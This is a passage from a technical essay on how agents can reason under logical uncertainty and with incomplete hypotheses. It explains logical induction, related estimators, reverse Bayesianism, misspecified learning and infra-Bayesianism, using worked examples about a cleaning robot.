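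The agent's probabilities for a sentence and its negation come to sum to 1 without a built-in rule, because an efficient trader could profit from any lasting deviation in the prices. Many of the theorems about logical inductors have proofs of this kind, each with its own trader.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. To set each day's prices, its core routine takes a single trader's strategy as input and looks for prices at which that trader places no order, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where the trader can't profit.

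Such prices exist if the trader's strategy is continuous. The proof uses an adjustment that adds the size of the trader's order to each price and cuts off the result at $0 and $1. The routine needs prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged, called a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

Repeating the adjustment may not find it. With the trader from the last example, prices of 40 and 45 cents rise to 55 and 60, then fall back to 40 and 45, and keep alternating forever. The algorithm instead searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. On day 10 the limit is 1/1,024 of a dollar. Our trader's gain, (1 − s)², must be no more than that, so the two prices must add up to within about 3 cents of $1.

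There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the prices must withstand all of them. The algorithm combines them into one large trader as follows:

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit. This produces every efficient trader at least once, even though no general procedure can identify which programs run in polynomial time.
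2. It gives each trader a copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n, so the calculation is finite.

The weights and budgets ensure that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If trader 3 exploited the market without its holdings ever falling as low as −$5, its $5 copy would never hit the budget. The combined trader would then receive 1/256 of trader 3's winnings, less at most $2 of losses from everyone else. Unlimited winnings divided by 256 are still unlimited, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. But the price-setting routine limits the combined trader's gains to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1. So no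 efficient trader exploits these prices.

### What the criterion implies

The price of every sentence settles down, so the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$$

always exists. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents a time, with never more than one share in hand.

These limits are also coherent. Theorems have limit 1 and refutable sentences have limit 0. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then

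$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi\text{ or }\psi)=\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)+\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi).$$

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction in Peano arithmetic will turn up within any computable number of steps, but its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1. If new symbols are added to stand for a stream of observations, the limiting probabilities ℙ∞ also give every finite string x at least C·M(x), where M is the Solomonoff prior and C is a positive constant.

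Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A program could price everything at 0 and change a sentence's price to 1 when its proof appears. Logical inductors are interesting because they often get there before the proof. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems that an efficient program can write down in order, however hard they are to prove. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

Suppose a slow program only ever prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. Let φₙ be the statement that it prints one of these numbers on input n. Running the program on input n might take until day 2ⁿ, but for large enough n, the inductor gives φₙ a probability close to 1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep making money by buying shares in these statements at a discount and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's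 unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

A logical inductor also learns relations between sentences. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on input n come to add up to 1, even while nobody can tell which is true. The same applies to the two programs from the previous section, one that tests whether a number is prime and one that searches for factors. If the second finds a factor whenever the first shows NOT PRIME, then the price of "the second finds a factor of n" comes to be at least as high as that of "the first shows NOT PRIME for n", give or take a shrinking error, before anyone has run either program on n. The robot that treated its programs as black boxes could not connect calculations that nobody had done.

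Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. If remote decimal digits of pi are like this, the inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1. More generally, let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable, and choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that pick out some of the predictions, such as all those near 80%. The average error on those predictions is

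$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i)-\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

If the weights sum to infinity and come from an efficient rule that is continuous in the prices, this error gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, because even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated for long periods. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with each block assigned a remote digit of pi. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false otherwise. A probability of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but if the last block turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 sentences are true. The average error does converge to 0 if the weights select predictions far enough apart for an efficient program to settle each one before the next is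 due.

A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. Let f(n) be some day after n, and let 𝔼ₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n of a number it has not yet worked out. Then the difference between the two sides of

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big)$$

shrinks to zero, so the inductor doesn't expect its later probabilities to be higher or lower on average than its present ones. This isn't yet trust. An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.5, and expects to end up certain of φ if it is false and certain of not-φ if it is true, also satisfies the equation. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, it says

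$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

Conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95%, the inductor already gives φ a probability of about 95% or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability, or price, passes p. The sharp version fails for sentences such as "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents", because if the price will be above 50 cents, the sentence is false.

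### How much of this a real agent could use

These theorems all concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. A market that priced every sentence at zero for its first million days, then carried on as a logical inductor would, would still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the probability that an agent should give today to 8,051 being prime.

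There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test whether a sentence is provable, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below $1 and so would be outside some margin after the day given for it. No such test exists for theories that include arithmetic.

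Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". They do not give a formula for it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which they leave open. If the traders place orders on 50 sentences, for example, there are more than a googol ways to price them in whole cents. To check one set of prices, the algorithm may have to consider 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, which is over a thousand trillion.

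The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on a question that matters. The robot with the $4 bet needed to know whether twenty more divisions were worth $1, but a logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a falsehood were true, which an agent has to ask when it considers actions that its own program will not take. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, in 1994, any statement can be derived from its negation, and ℙ∞ gives the negation probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the way the algorithm revises its probabilities is not very transparent.

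Logical induction shows that a computable agent can have many of the desirable properties of coherent probabilities without omniscience, and that a single condition is enough to produce them. No one could run it on a robot, but Garrabrant and colleagues hope it will lead to practical methods that resemble it, as useful techniques for combining forecasts resemble Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. They say this still has to be tested empirically.

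### Other ways to assign the probabilities

Abram Demski had earlier defined a prior over theories in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). A process draws sentences at random, with each extra symbol halving a sentence's chance of being drawn. It keeps each sentence unless the sentence contradicts those already kept or follows from them, and it continues forever. The prior probability of φ is the probability that the kept sentences imply φ. This prior is coherent, and an algorithm can approximate it in the limit. A later version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* draws programs instead of sentences. But coherence in the limit guarantees little about the guesses along the way. An algorithm could give probability 1 to both "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" until it finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

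Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther gave up more computability in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They work in higher-order logic, which can make statements about functions and properties as well as about individual things. They use Gaifman's condition on limits to make general laws learnable from examples, so that an agent that had seen every instance of a law would be certain of the law. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution has no computable approximation. They also cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach beliefs that are coherent in even a very weak sense, satisfy Gaifman's condition, and avoid extreme probabilities for unsettled sentences. Logical inductors are computable, so they can't learn every true general law in this way.

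Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed optimal polynomial-time estimators in 2016. An estimator answers a class of questions, such as "is this n-digit number prime?", with the questions of each size drawn from a given probability distribution. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time method has a noticeably smaller average squared error. This makes its answers behave like probabilities. If efficient methods can't tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is yes for 30% of them, then answering 0.3 to each gives an average squared error of 0.21, while answering 0.5 gives 0.25. These estimators run in polynomial time, though in some of the existence proofs they also receive a string of advice for each problem size. The guarantee applies only to the average error over the chosen distribution, so it doesn't limit the error on a question that is rare under that distribution.

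Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, started instead from the informal arguments that mathematicians use. Their heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. For example, about one number in nine near 8,051 is prime, so if we treat n and n + 2 as independent, both are prime about once in 81 cases. A further argument, that n + 2 is odd whenever n is an odd prime, doubles the estimate. Neither step is a proof, and a later argument can overturn either one. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this programme in 2022. They listed properties that an estimator should have but did not give a general algorithm that has them.

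In 2025 Neyman stated a related conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A random reversible circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros, and by chance about a thousand of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. The conjecture, which covers circuits of every size, is that whenever a circuit has no such outputs, there is a short explanation that an efficient checker can verify, and that the same checker would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

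Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the missing connection to decisions in their 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a series of choices and estimates the reward it will get from each. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and predict its reward. A rational agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on ignoring it only if the actual rewards fall short of the predictions.

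An auction among hypotheses can produce this behaviour. Suppose the agent must choose each day between a sure 30 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is even. The hypothesis with the highest bid makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that bids 90 cents to take the ticket loses an average of about 40 cents each time and runs out of money, while one that bids just under 50 cents can keep bidding. If no efficient hypothesis can predict whether the digits are even better than chance, the agent comes to value the ticket at 50 cents. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantee for a single decision.

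| Approach | What it takes in | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A growing list of theorems | No efficient trader gains without limit at bounded risk | Computable, but far too slow to use |
| Demski's prior | Axioms and randomly drawn sentences | Coherence in the limit | Limit computable |
| Hutter and co-authors' probabilities | Sentences of higher-order logic | Coherence, and learning general laws from instances | No computable approximation |
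| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | A class of questions and a distribution over them | Nearly the lowest average squared error of any efficient method | Polynomial time, sometimes with advice |
| Heuristic estimators | A quantity and some informal arguments | Only a list of desired properties so far | No general algorithm |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A series of choices and their rewards | The agent keeps testing promising hypotheses and follows those that deliver | Slightly more time than the hypotheses need |

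### Does an agent need logic at all?

The first three approaches in the table assign probabilities to sentences in a formal language. Kosoy's estimators and bounded inductive rationality do not use a formal language. Demski and Kosoy debated in 2019 whether an agent is worse off without one.

Kosoy thinks researchers should first specify what an agent ought to achieve, usually a limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best available policy, and then find out what achieves it. Prediction meets this standard because there are natural models in which better predictions lead to better actions. Kosoy knew of no similar result for logic and was not convinced that there was one. An agent will only ever run a program for a limited time, so it needs to learn which computations are worth running and what it can infer from them about its surroundings. Theorems about computations it can't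 run seemed to Kosoy either intractable or redundant.

Demski replied that some important thinking happens before there is any reward to learn from. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can get better by working through positions in their head, without playing a game. Similarly, an agent could become good at judging programs that it can't run by practising on ones that it can. Demski was also reluctant to limit the agent to questions that a computation can settle, because any such limit might exclude something useful. Logical induction had also explained how a mathematician can reasonably believe a conjecture, which Demski wanted to understand. Demski accepted that people can't be using logical induction to do this, because it takes too much computation.

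Kosoy then sketched an agent that gets much of what Demski wanted. It learns from rewards and is connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose a short program describes part of the agent's surroundings. The agent can discover this from a few observations, but the program is too slow to use when the agent has to act. A much longer program gives the same answers quickly, but the agent would need a huge number of observations to find it from observations alone. In its spare time, the agent can run both programs, learn that they give the same answers, and then use the fast one. It has then learned something about the world by thinking, without formal proofs. Demski agreed that this captured part of the idea, and Kosoy said that logical induction had helped move Kosoy's own work towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

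Demski and Kosoy eventually agreed that an agent should learn from computations as well as from observations, but they still disagreed about whether a formal language adds anything. The chess example doesn't settle this, because Kosoy's agent could also practise on its computer. Demski's case is stronger for general claims, such as "this program never prints 3". One run can refute that claim, but no number of runs can prove it. A logical inductor assigns the sentence a probability and relates it to the probabilities of other sentences. Kosoy's agent could learn to expect that the next run won't print 3, and Kosoy would say that this is all it needs to act well.

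Demski and Kosoy also discussed a game between programs that can read each other's code. Demski wanted a theory of rationality that explains why a single round of such a game can resemble a long series of rounds. Kosoy would study a population of learning agents that play a sequence of one-round games and get better at predicting one another from their code. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes two kinds of successful strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two copies of it cooperate with each other. Other programs usually run the opponent's code and respond to what it does, but sometimes act without running it to avoid an endless loop. Levine suggests logical induction when a program needs a degree of confidence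 about its opponent before any proof is available. Kosoy's agents would base that confidence on the opponents they had already met.

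## What if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

After the cat arrives, the cleaning robot becomes convinced that an armchair moves around at night. More time to think would not correct this belief, because even a logical inductor assigns probabilities only to sentences in the language it starts with, and the robot's language has no way to describe a cat.

The robot could be in any of three situations. It may never have thought of animals at all. It may know about animals but have no hypothesis that fits this one, so the true world lies outside its hypothesis class. (This can be deliberate, as when an engineer who knows about relativity designs a bridge with Newtonian mechanics.) Or the robot may be unsure which concepts to use, for example whether to sort what is in a room into furniture and dirt, or into things that move by themselves and things that don't.

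### Why evidence cannot supply a missing hypothesis

Bayes's rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. If the prior is 0, then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\times 0}{P(E)}=0$$

whatever the robot sees. Philosophers with Bayesian leanings therefore tend to be generous with non-zero priors, as Autzen (2017) notes in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*. But an agent can only be generous to hypotheses it has. A robot that has never thought of cats has no sentence "there is a cat" to which it could give even a zero.

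In *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), Carr treats probabilities as undefined for possibilities that an agent can't entertain. If an action could result in one of these possibilities, its expected utility is undefined too. Carr denies that this is a failure of rationality. Someone who has never seen red can't conceive of what seeing it is like, and rationality doesn't require anyone to have had particular experiences.

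According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, the theorems showing that Bayesian agents converge on the truth apply only if one of the agent's initial hypotheses is true, and the standard conception of Bayesianism doesn't allow the agent to change its set of hypotheses later, even when the set starts to look faulty.

### Adding a possibility

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for changing the list, now known as reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same:

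$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Suppose the robot hears a noise at night and assigns probability 0.6 to the pipes and 0.4 to the neighbours. Then it learns about cats and assigns 0.5 to a cat. The pipes drop to 0.3 and the neighbours to 0.2. Their ratio is still 3 to 2. If the robot later rules out the cat, ordinary conditioning restores 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the rule's name.

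Nothing in the rule determines the cat's share, which could as well have been 0.01. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gets more definite answers from the statistics of discovering new species. Suppose an agent has picked up n objects of k different kinds, including nⱼ of kind j. Then

$$P(\text{next is a new kind})=\frac{\alpha k+\theta}{n+\theta},\qquad P(\text{next is kind }j)=\frac{n_j-\alpha}{n+\theta}$$

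where θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the start, and α how much each novelty makes it expect more. Say the robot has found 5 socks, 3 coins and a button, with α = 0.5 and θ = 1. It gives a new kind of object probability 2.5/10 = 0.25, a sock 0.45 and a coin 0.25. If the next object is a hairpin, the sock falls to 4.5/11 and the coin to 2.5/11. Their ratio is 9 to 5 before and after, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

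The robot can thus assign a sensible probability to finding something new without a concept of a hairpin. But the formulas assume that the order in which new things turn up carries no information. They also give only the probability of finding something new, but a robot usually also needs to know what the new thing will do.

Becoming aware of something new can itself be evidence. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, imagine an agent that sees someone act strangely and concludes that the person is irrational. The agent then becomes aware of a fact it had never considered. It now knows that it did not fully understand the situation, so it thinks it more likely that the person had a good reason.

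Halpern and Piermont model this with shadow propositions, which stand in for things the agent has no concept of. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that it has thought of everything relevant, and in that case assigns probability 0.9 to the person being irrational. In the remaining 20%, where there is a shadow proposition, it assigns 0.2. Its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When it becomes aware of something new, it discards the worlds in which there was nothing left to discover, and the probability falls to 0.2.

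A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that this agent has learned an ordinary fact, that it had missed something, and that learning facts is supposed to change the odds. This reply is fair, and Karni and Vierø's 2013 rule was for agents with no beliefs about their own unawareness. But an agent that never suspects it has missed something is a poor model of a robot that will keep meeting new things.

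The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a different problem. A guest in a shared flat hears singing in the shower. The guest thinks only two people live there, the landlord and a tenant named Bob, and gives probability 0.6 to Bob being the singer and 0.4 to the landlord. "A tenant is singing" therefore also gets 0.6. Then the guest realizes there may be a second tenant, and gives 0.5 to that person being the singer. Under the rule, Bob drops to 0.3 and the landlord to 0.2, but "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.8. The ratio of its probability to that of "the landlord is singing" has changed from 3:2 to 4:1. The guest could have considered both sentences from the start, so the rule can't hold for every old sentence. It can hold for the old scenarios, if something settles which sentences describe the same scenario as before.

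Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, also philosophers, reject the rule as a general requirement. In one of their cases, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house, and suspects an affair. Another person then suggests that the two are planning a surprise party. This would explain the evidence, so the suggestion lowers the probability of "they are having an affair" more than that of "they are just good friends".

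In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) offers a looser rule called extended Bayesianism. The agent first assigns probabilities to the new possibilities in any way that preserves its old probabilities, then conditions as usual. For example, suppose a patient gives disease A probability 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then says that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. If the patient splits C's probability equally, each variant gets 1/8, and ruling one out leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A different split would give different numbers, but A must remain twice as probable as B because the tests ruled out no part of either.

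The rule barely constrains the agent's new beliefs when the discovery splits every possibility the agent had in mind. Suppose the doctor reports that the patient carries a newly discovered gene, found in some sufferers from each disease. The patient's old beliefs contain no information about how common the gene is in each group, so the rule allows any new probabilities, as long as anything that had probability 0 still does. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift and considers this lack of constraint appropriate. That seems right, but it leaves the agent without guidance when its concepts have changed most.

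### "None of the above"

An older method is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". Say the robot gives 0.5 to the pipes, 0.3 to the neighbours and 0.2 to the catch-all. When it learns about cats, it can take the cat's probability out of the 0.2 and leave the other two probabilities unchanged.

The catch-all causes a problem when the robot has to update on evidence. Suppose the robot finds a tuft of fur, which has probability 0.01 if the pipes made the noise and 0.02 if the neighbours did. To apply Bayes's rule, it also needs the probability of finding fur if the cause is something it hasn't thought of. If it uses 0.01, the probability of the catch-all falls from 0.2 to about 0.15. If it uses 0.5, that probability rises to about 0.90. The robot has no basis for either figure. It can still compare the pipes with the neighbours, whose odds are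 now 5 to 6 whichever figure it uses, but it can't tell whether to believe either explanation. It also can't assume that the catch-all gives a probability of 1 to whatever happens, because the catch-all would then beat even a true hypothesis whose predictions were uncertain.

### Choosing between sets of concepts

An agent can have several sets of concepts and still not know which to use. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent smaller than its world needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs as well as more detailed ones. These models may contradict each other. A contradiction can be harmless, since the high-level model is only an approximation, or it can be a sign that one of the models needs revising. Ordinary probability theory gives no good account of how to distinguish these cases, or of when to switch to the more detailed model.

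If both models predict the robot's sensor readings, it can score them on those readings. But a model of furniture predicts that the chair will be in the kitchen, and a model of pixels predicts patches of brown, so the robot needs some way to translate between them. (A robot told to keep the armchair clean must also work out what that means in terms of pixels.)

Carr asks how to compare two states of belief that use different concepts. Carr thinks it can be irrational to abandon a concept without new evidence and rational to gain one, so there must be some way to compare them. But the natural ways to score beliefs give bad results. If we add up the accuracy of all an agent's beliefs, a thousand beliefs that score 0.01 each beat ten that score 0.9 each. If we take the average instead, an agent can raise its score by forgetting the subjects it finds difficult. Carr's discussion is also about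 ideal agents with unlimited memory, whereas a robot with a small memory has a good reason to drop concepts it rarely uses.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Statisticians call a learning problem misspecified when the truth is outside the hypothesis class, and realizable when it is inside. A coin is enough to show what can happen. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3, and starts with 0.5 on each. Heads are twice as likely if the chance is 2/3, and tails are half as likely. Each head therefore doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After H heads and T tails, the odds are

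$$\frac{P(2/3\mid\text{tosses})}{P(1/3\mid\text{tosses})}=2^{H-T}$$

A fair coin rarely gives equal numbers of heads and tails. The standard deviation of H − T after n tosses is √n, which is 100 after 10,000 tosses. The gap is at least 100 in about a third of runs and at least 67 in half of them. Odds of around 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or a million trillion trillion to 1, are therefore typical, and they leave the agent almost certain of a false hypothesis.

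The agent also keeps changing which hypothesis it favours. H − T is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often, and after each return either hypothesis may become the favourite. The chance that the favourite changes at least once between the 10,000th and 20,000th tosses is about one half.

The tosses show that both hypotheses are wrong. Suppose there are 5,050 heads. With a chance of 2/3 we would expect about 6,667, with a standard deviation of 47, so the count is 34 standard deviations too low. But the agent never makes this comparison, because Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Since 1/3 fits slightly worse than 2/3, the agent favors 2/3 and pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next toss is heads. It expects to make nearly 7 cents but loses 10 cents on average.

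Autzen analyses a version in which each hypothesis covers a range, for example every chance of heads above 0.6 and every chance below 0.4. The result is much the same. After enough tosses, one of the two hypotheses is almost sure to have a probability close to 1, and it is equally likely to be either. If the ranges extend to 1/2, each hypothesis's probability can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, and it exceeds 0.9 one time in ten.

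These examples depend on a tie between two hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. When one false hypothesis is closer than the rest, the agent usually settles on it, and this may be all that an engineer needs. But a changing world can cause trouble even without a tie. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin but assumes that the bias never changes. The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives the side that has just come up a probability of about 2/3, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

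Autzen cites a distinction between an "overconfident" Bayesian, who looks only at the probabilities of the models, and a "humble" one, who also checks the models against the data. This check would show within a few hundred tosses that none of the agent's hypotheses fits the coin. But it is an addition to Bayesian updating, and the agent would still have to come up with a better hypothesis.

### What if every computable world is on the list?

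A defender of the Solomonoff prior can reply that all these agents were given too few hypotheses. One program generates the doubling runs, another treats tosses as fair, and presumably another describes a flat with a cat in it. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to all of them before the first observation.

This reply is strong for prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the world doesn't even have to be computable, because the limit on the agent's losses holds against every computable predictor, whatever produces the data. The coin example shows why the length of the list matters. The agent with two hypotheses never does more than 1 bit worse than the better of them. But over 10,000 tosses it does about 800 bits worse than a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time, which is on Solomonoff's list but not on the agent's.

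The limit can still be too high to be useful. It is the length of the program in bits, so if the shortest good model of a cat takes up a megabyte, the agent may lose eight million bits before it catches up. And good predictions don't guarantee good actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume the true environment is in its class. They add that without this assumption, an agent with a limited predictive loss may still be badly calibrated, or wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causes.

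No real agent can use the full list anyway. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Kosoy's complaint that ordinary Bayesian agents are dogmatic, because all their hypotheses are easy to compute and so they are certain that the world is too. One reader objected that an agent can sometimes learn about a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can ask about a network of 100 points that are all linked to one another. The answer will be 100 if it is the first function and 1 if it is the second, so the agent learns which one it is.

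The reply was that such cases are contrived. A realistic agent needs a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that the agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Any class is very unlikely to meet all three conditions. This is a judgement, not a theorem, but counterexamples outside mathematics are hard to think of. An agent that is part of the universe has even less room for such a description.

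Even the full list would not give the robot a usable concept of a cat. A program can predict every pixel from the robot's camera without having any part that corresponds to the cat, and the robot would have to find such a part before it could plan to avoid stepping on the cat's tail.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel responded with infra-Bayesianism, a theory they announced in 2020 that doesn't require a hypothesis to describe the whole world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as building on imprecise probability, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant to deal with worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class.

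*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black, but they pay less for either bet if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability for red explains this, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1, but a set of probabilities can. If the probability of drawing red from the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for either colour is 0.4, so someone who values bets by their worst case would value both at $40.

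In general, the agent has a credal set κ, which is a closed and convex set of distributions. (Convex means that it includes every mixture of its members.) The agent picks the action whose worst expected reward is highest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)]$$

Here b is the unknown state of the world and r(a, b) is the reward for action a in that state.

For the coin, one hypothesis could be that each toss has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, which may vary in any way from toss to toss. A fair coin satisfies this, even though 0.5 isn't listed as a separate hypothesis. The agent will buy a $1 ticket on heads at 30 cents, because even in the worst case it gains 10 cents on average. It refuses to pay 60 cents, the price at which the other agent lost money. It also refuses to pay 45 cents, which would have been a good deal with a fair coin.

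Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a hypothesis of this kind true if the world never violates it, so several can be true at once. In one of their examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. But it has only a range of possible behaviour for the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier.

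The agent doesn't know at first which hypotheses are true and has to learn. Appel and Kosoy measure how well it does by its regret. For a hypothesis M, let f(a) be the worst expected reward of action a that M allows. Over T rounds, the regret is

$$\max_{\theta\text{ obeys }M}\Big(T\max_a f(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

where θ ranges over the environments that never break M, and rₜ is the reward in round t. In several settings they prove that regret grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If several hypotheses are true, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to, or exceeds, the best that any of them guarantees. This is a real guarantee for an agent with no complete description of its world.

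Kosoy applies the theory to a city's traffic lights. Some features of the traffic are stable, such as the total number of trips. Others, such as whether people go to the beach or the cinema, change unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The agent learns the stable features and plans for the worst case on the rest.

Updating on evidence needs care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws a ball. The agent gets $100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise gets $100 for correctly guessing whether it is red or black. A plan to guess black pays out on black or yellow, so it is worth $67 whatever the proportion. A plan to guess red pays out on red or yellow and is worth only $33 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent should plan to guess black.

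Now it hears that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each possible mixture separately and looks at the worst case again, the chance of black could be 0, since all 60 balls might have been yellow, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. It would switch to red and abandon the better plan. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by attaching a number to each distribution to record the value of whatever didn't happen. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, observing L changes a distribution μ, with weight λ and attached number b, to

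$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

before rescaling. The first part keeps only the outcomes in which L happens, and the second adds the expected reward g from the others. A mixture with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so its attached number is $67. Guessing black still totals $67 for every mixture, guessing red can total as little as $33, and the agent sticks to its plan. In return, it has to let money that it can no longer win influence its choice.

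Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems with a few outcomes and no memory of earlier states. It had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents. When each hypothesis is a single distribution, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

These guarantees use a weaker standard than most work on regret, which compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by always taking the action that is best in its actual environment, or the single action that turns out best once all the rounds are over. Here the comparison is with the best worst case, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges is easier to match. An agent can meet this standard and still pass up most of what it could have earned, as with the ticket at 45 cents. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason for the change, because in some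 environments with many steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their algorithm for the many-step case is also too slow to use, and they leave open whether a fast one can match its regret.

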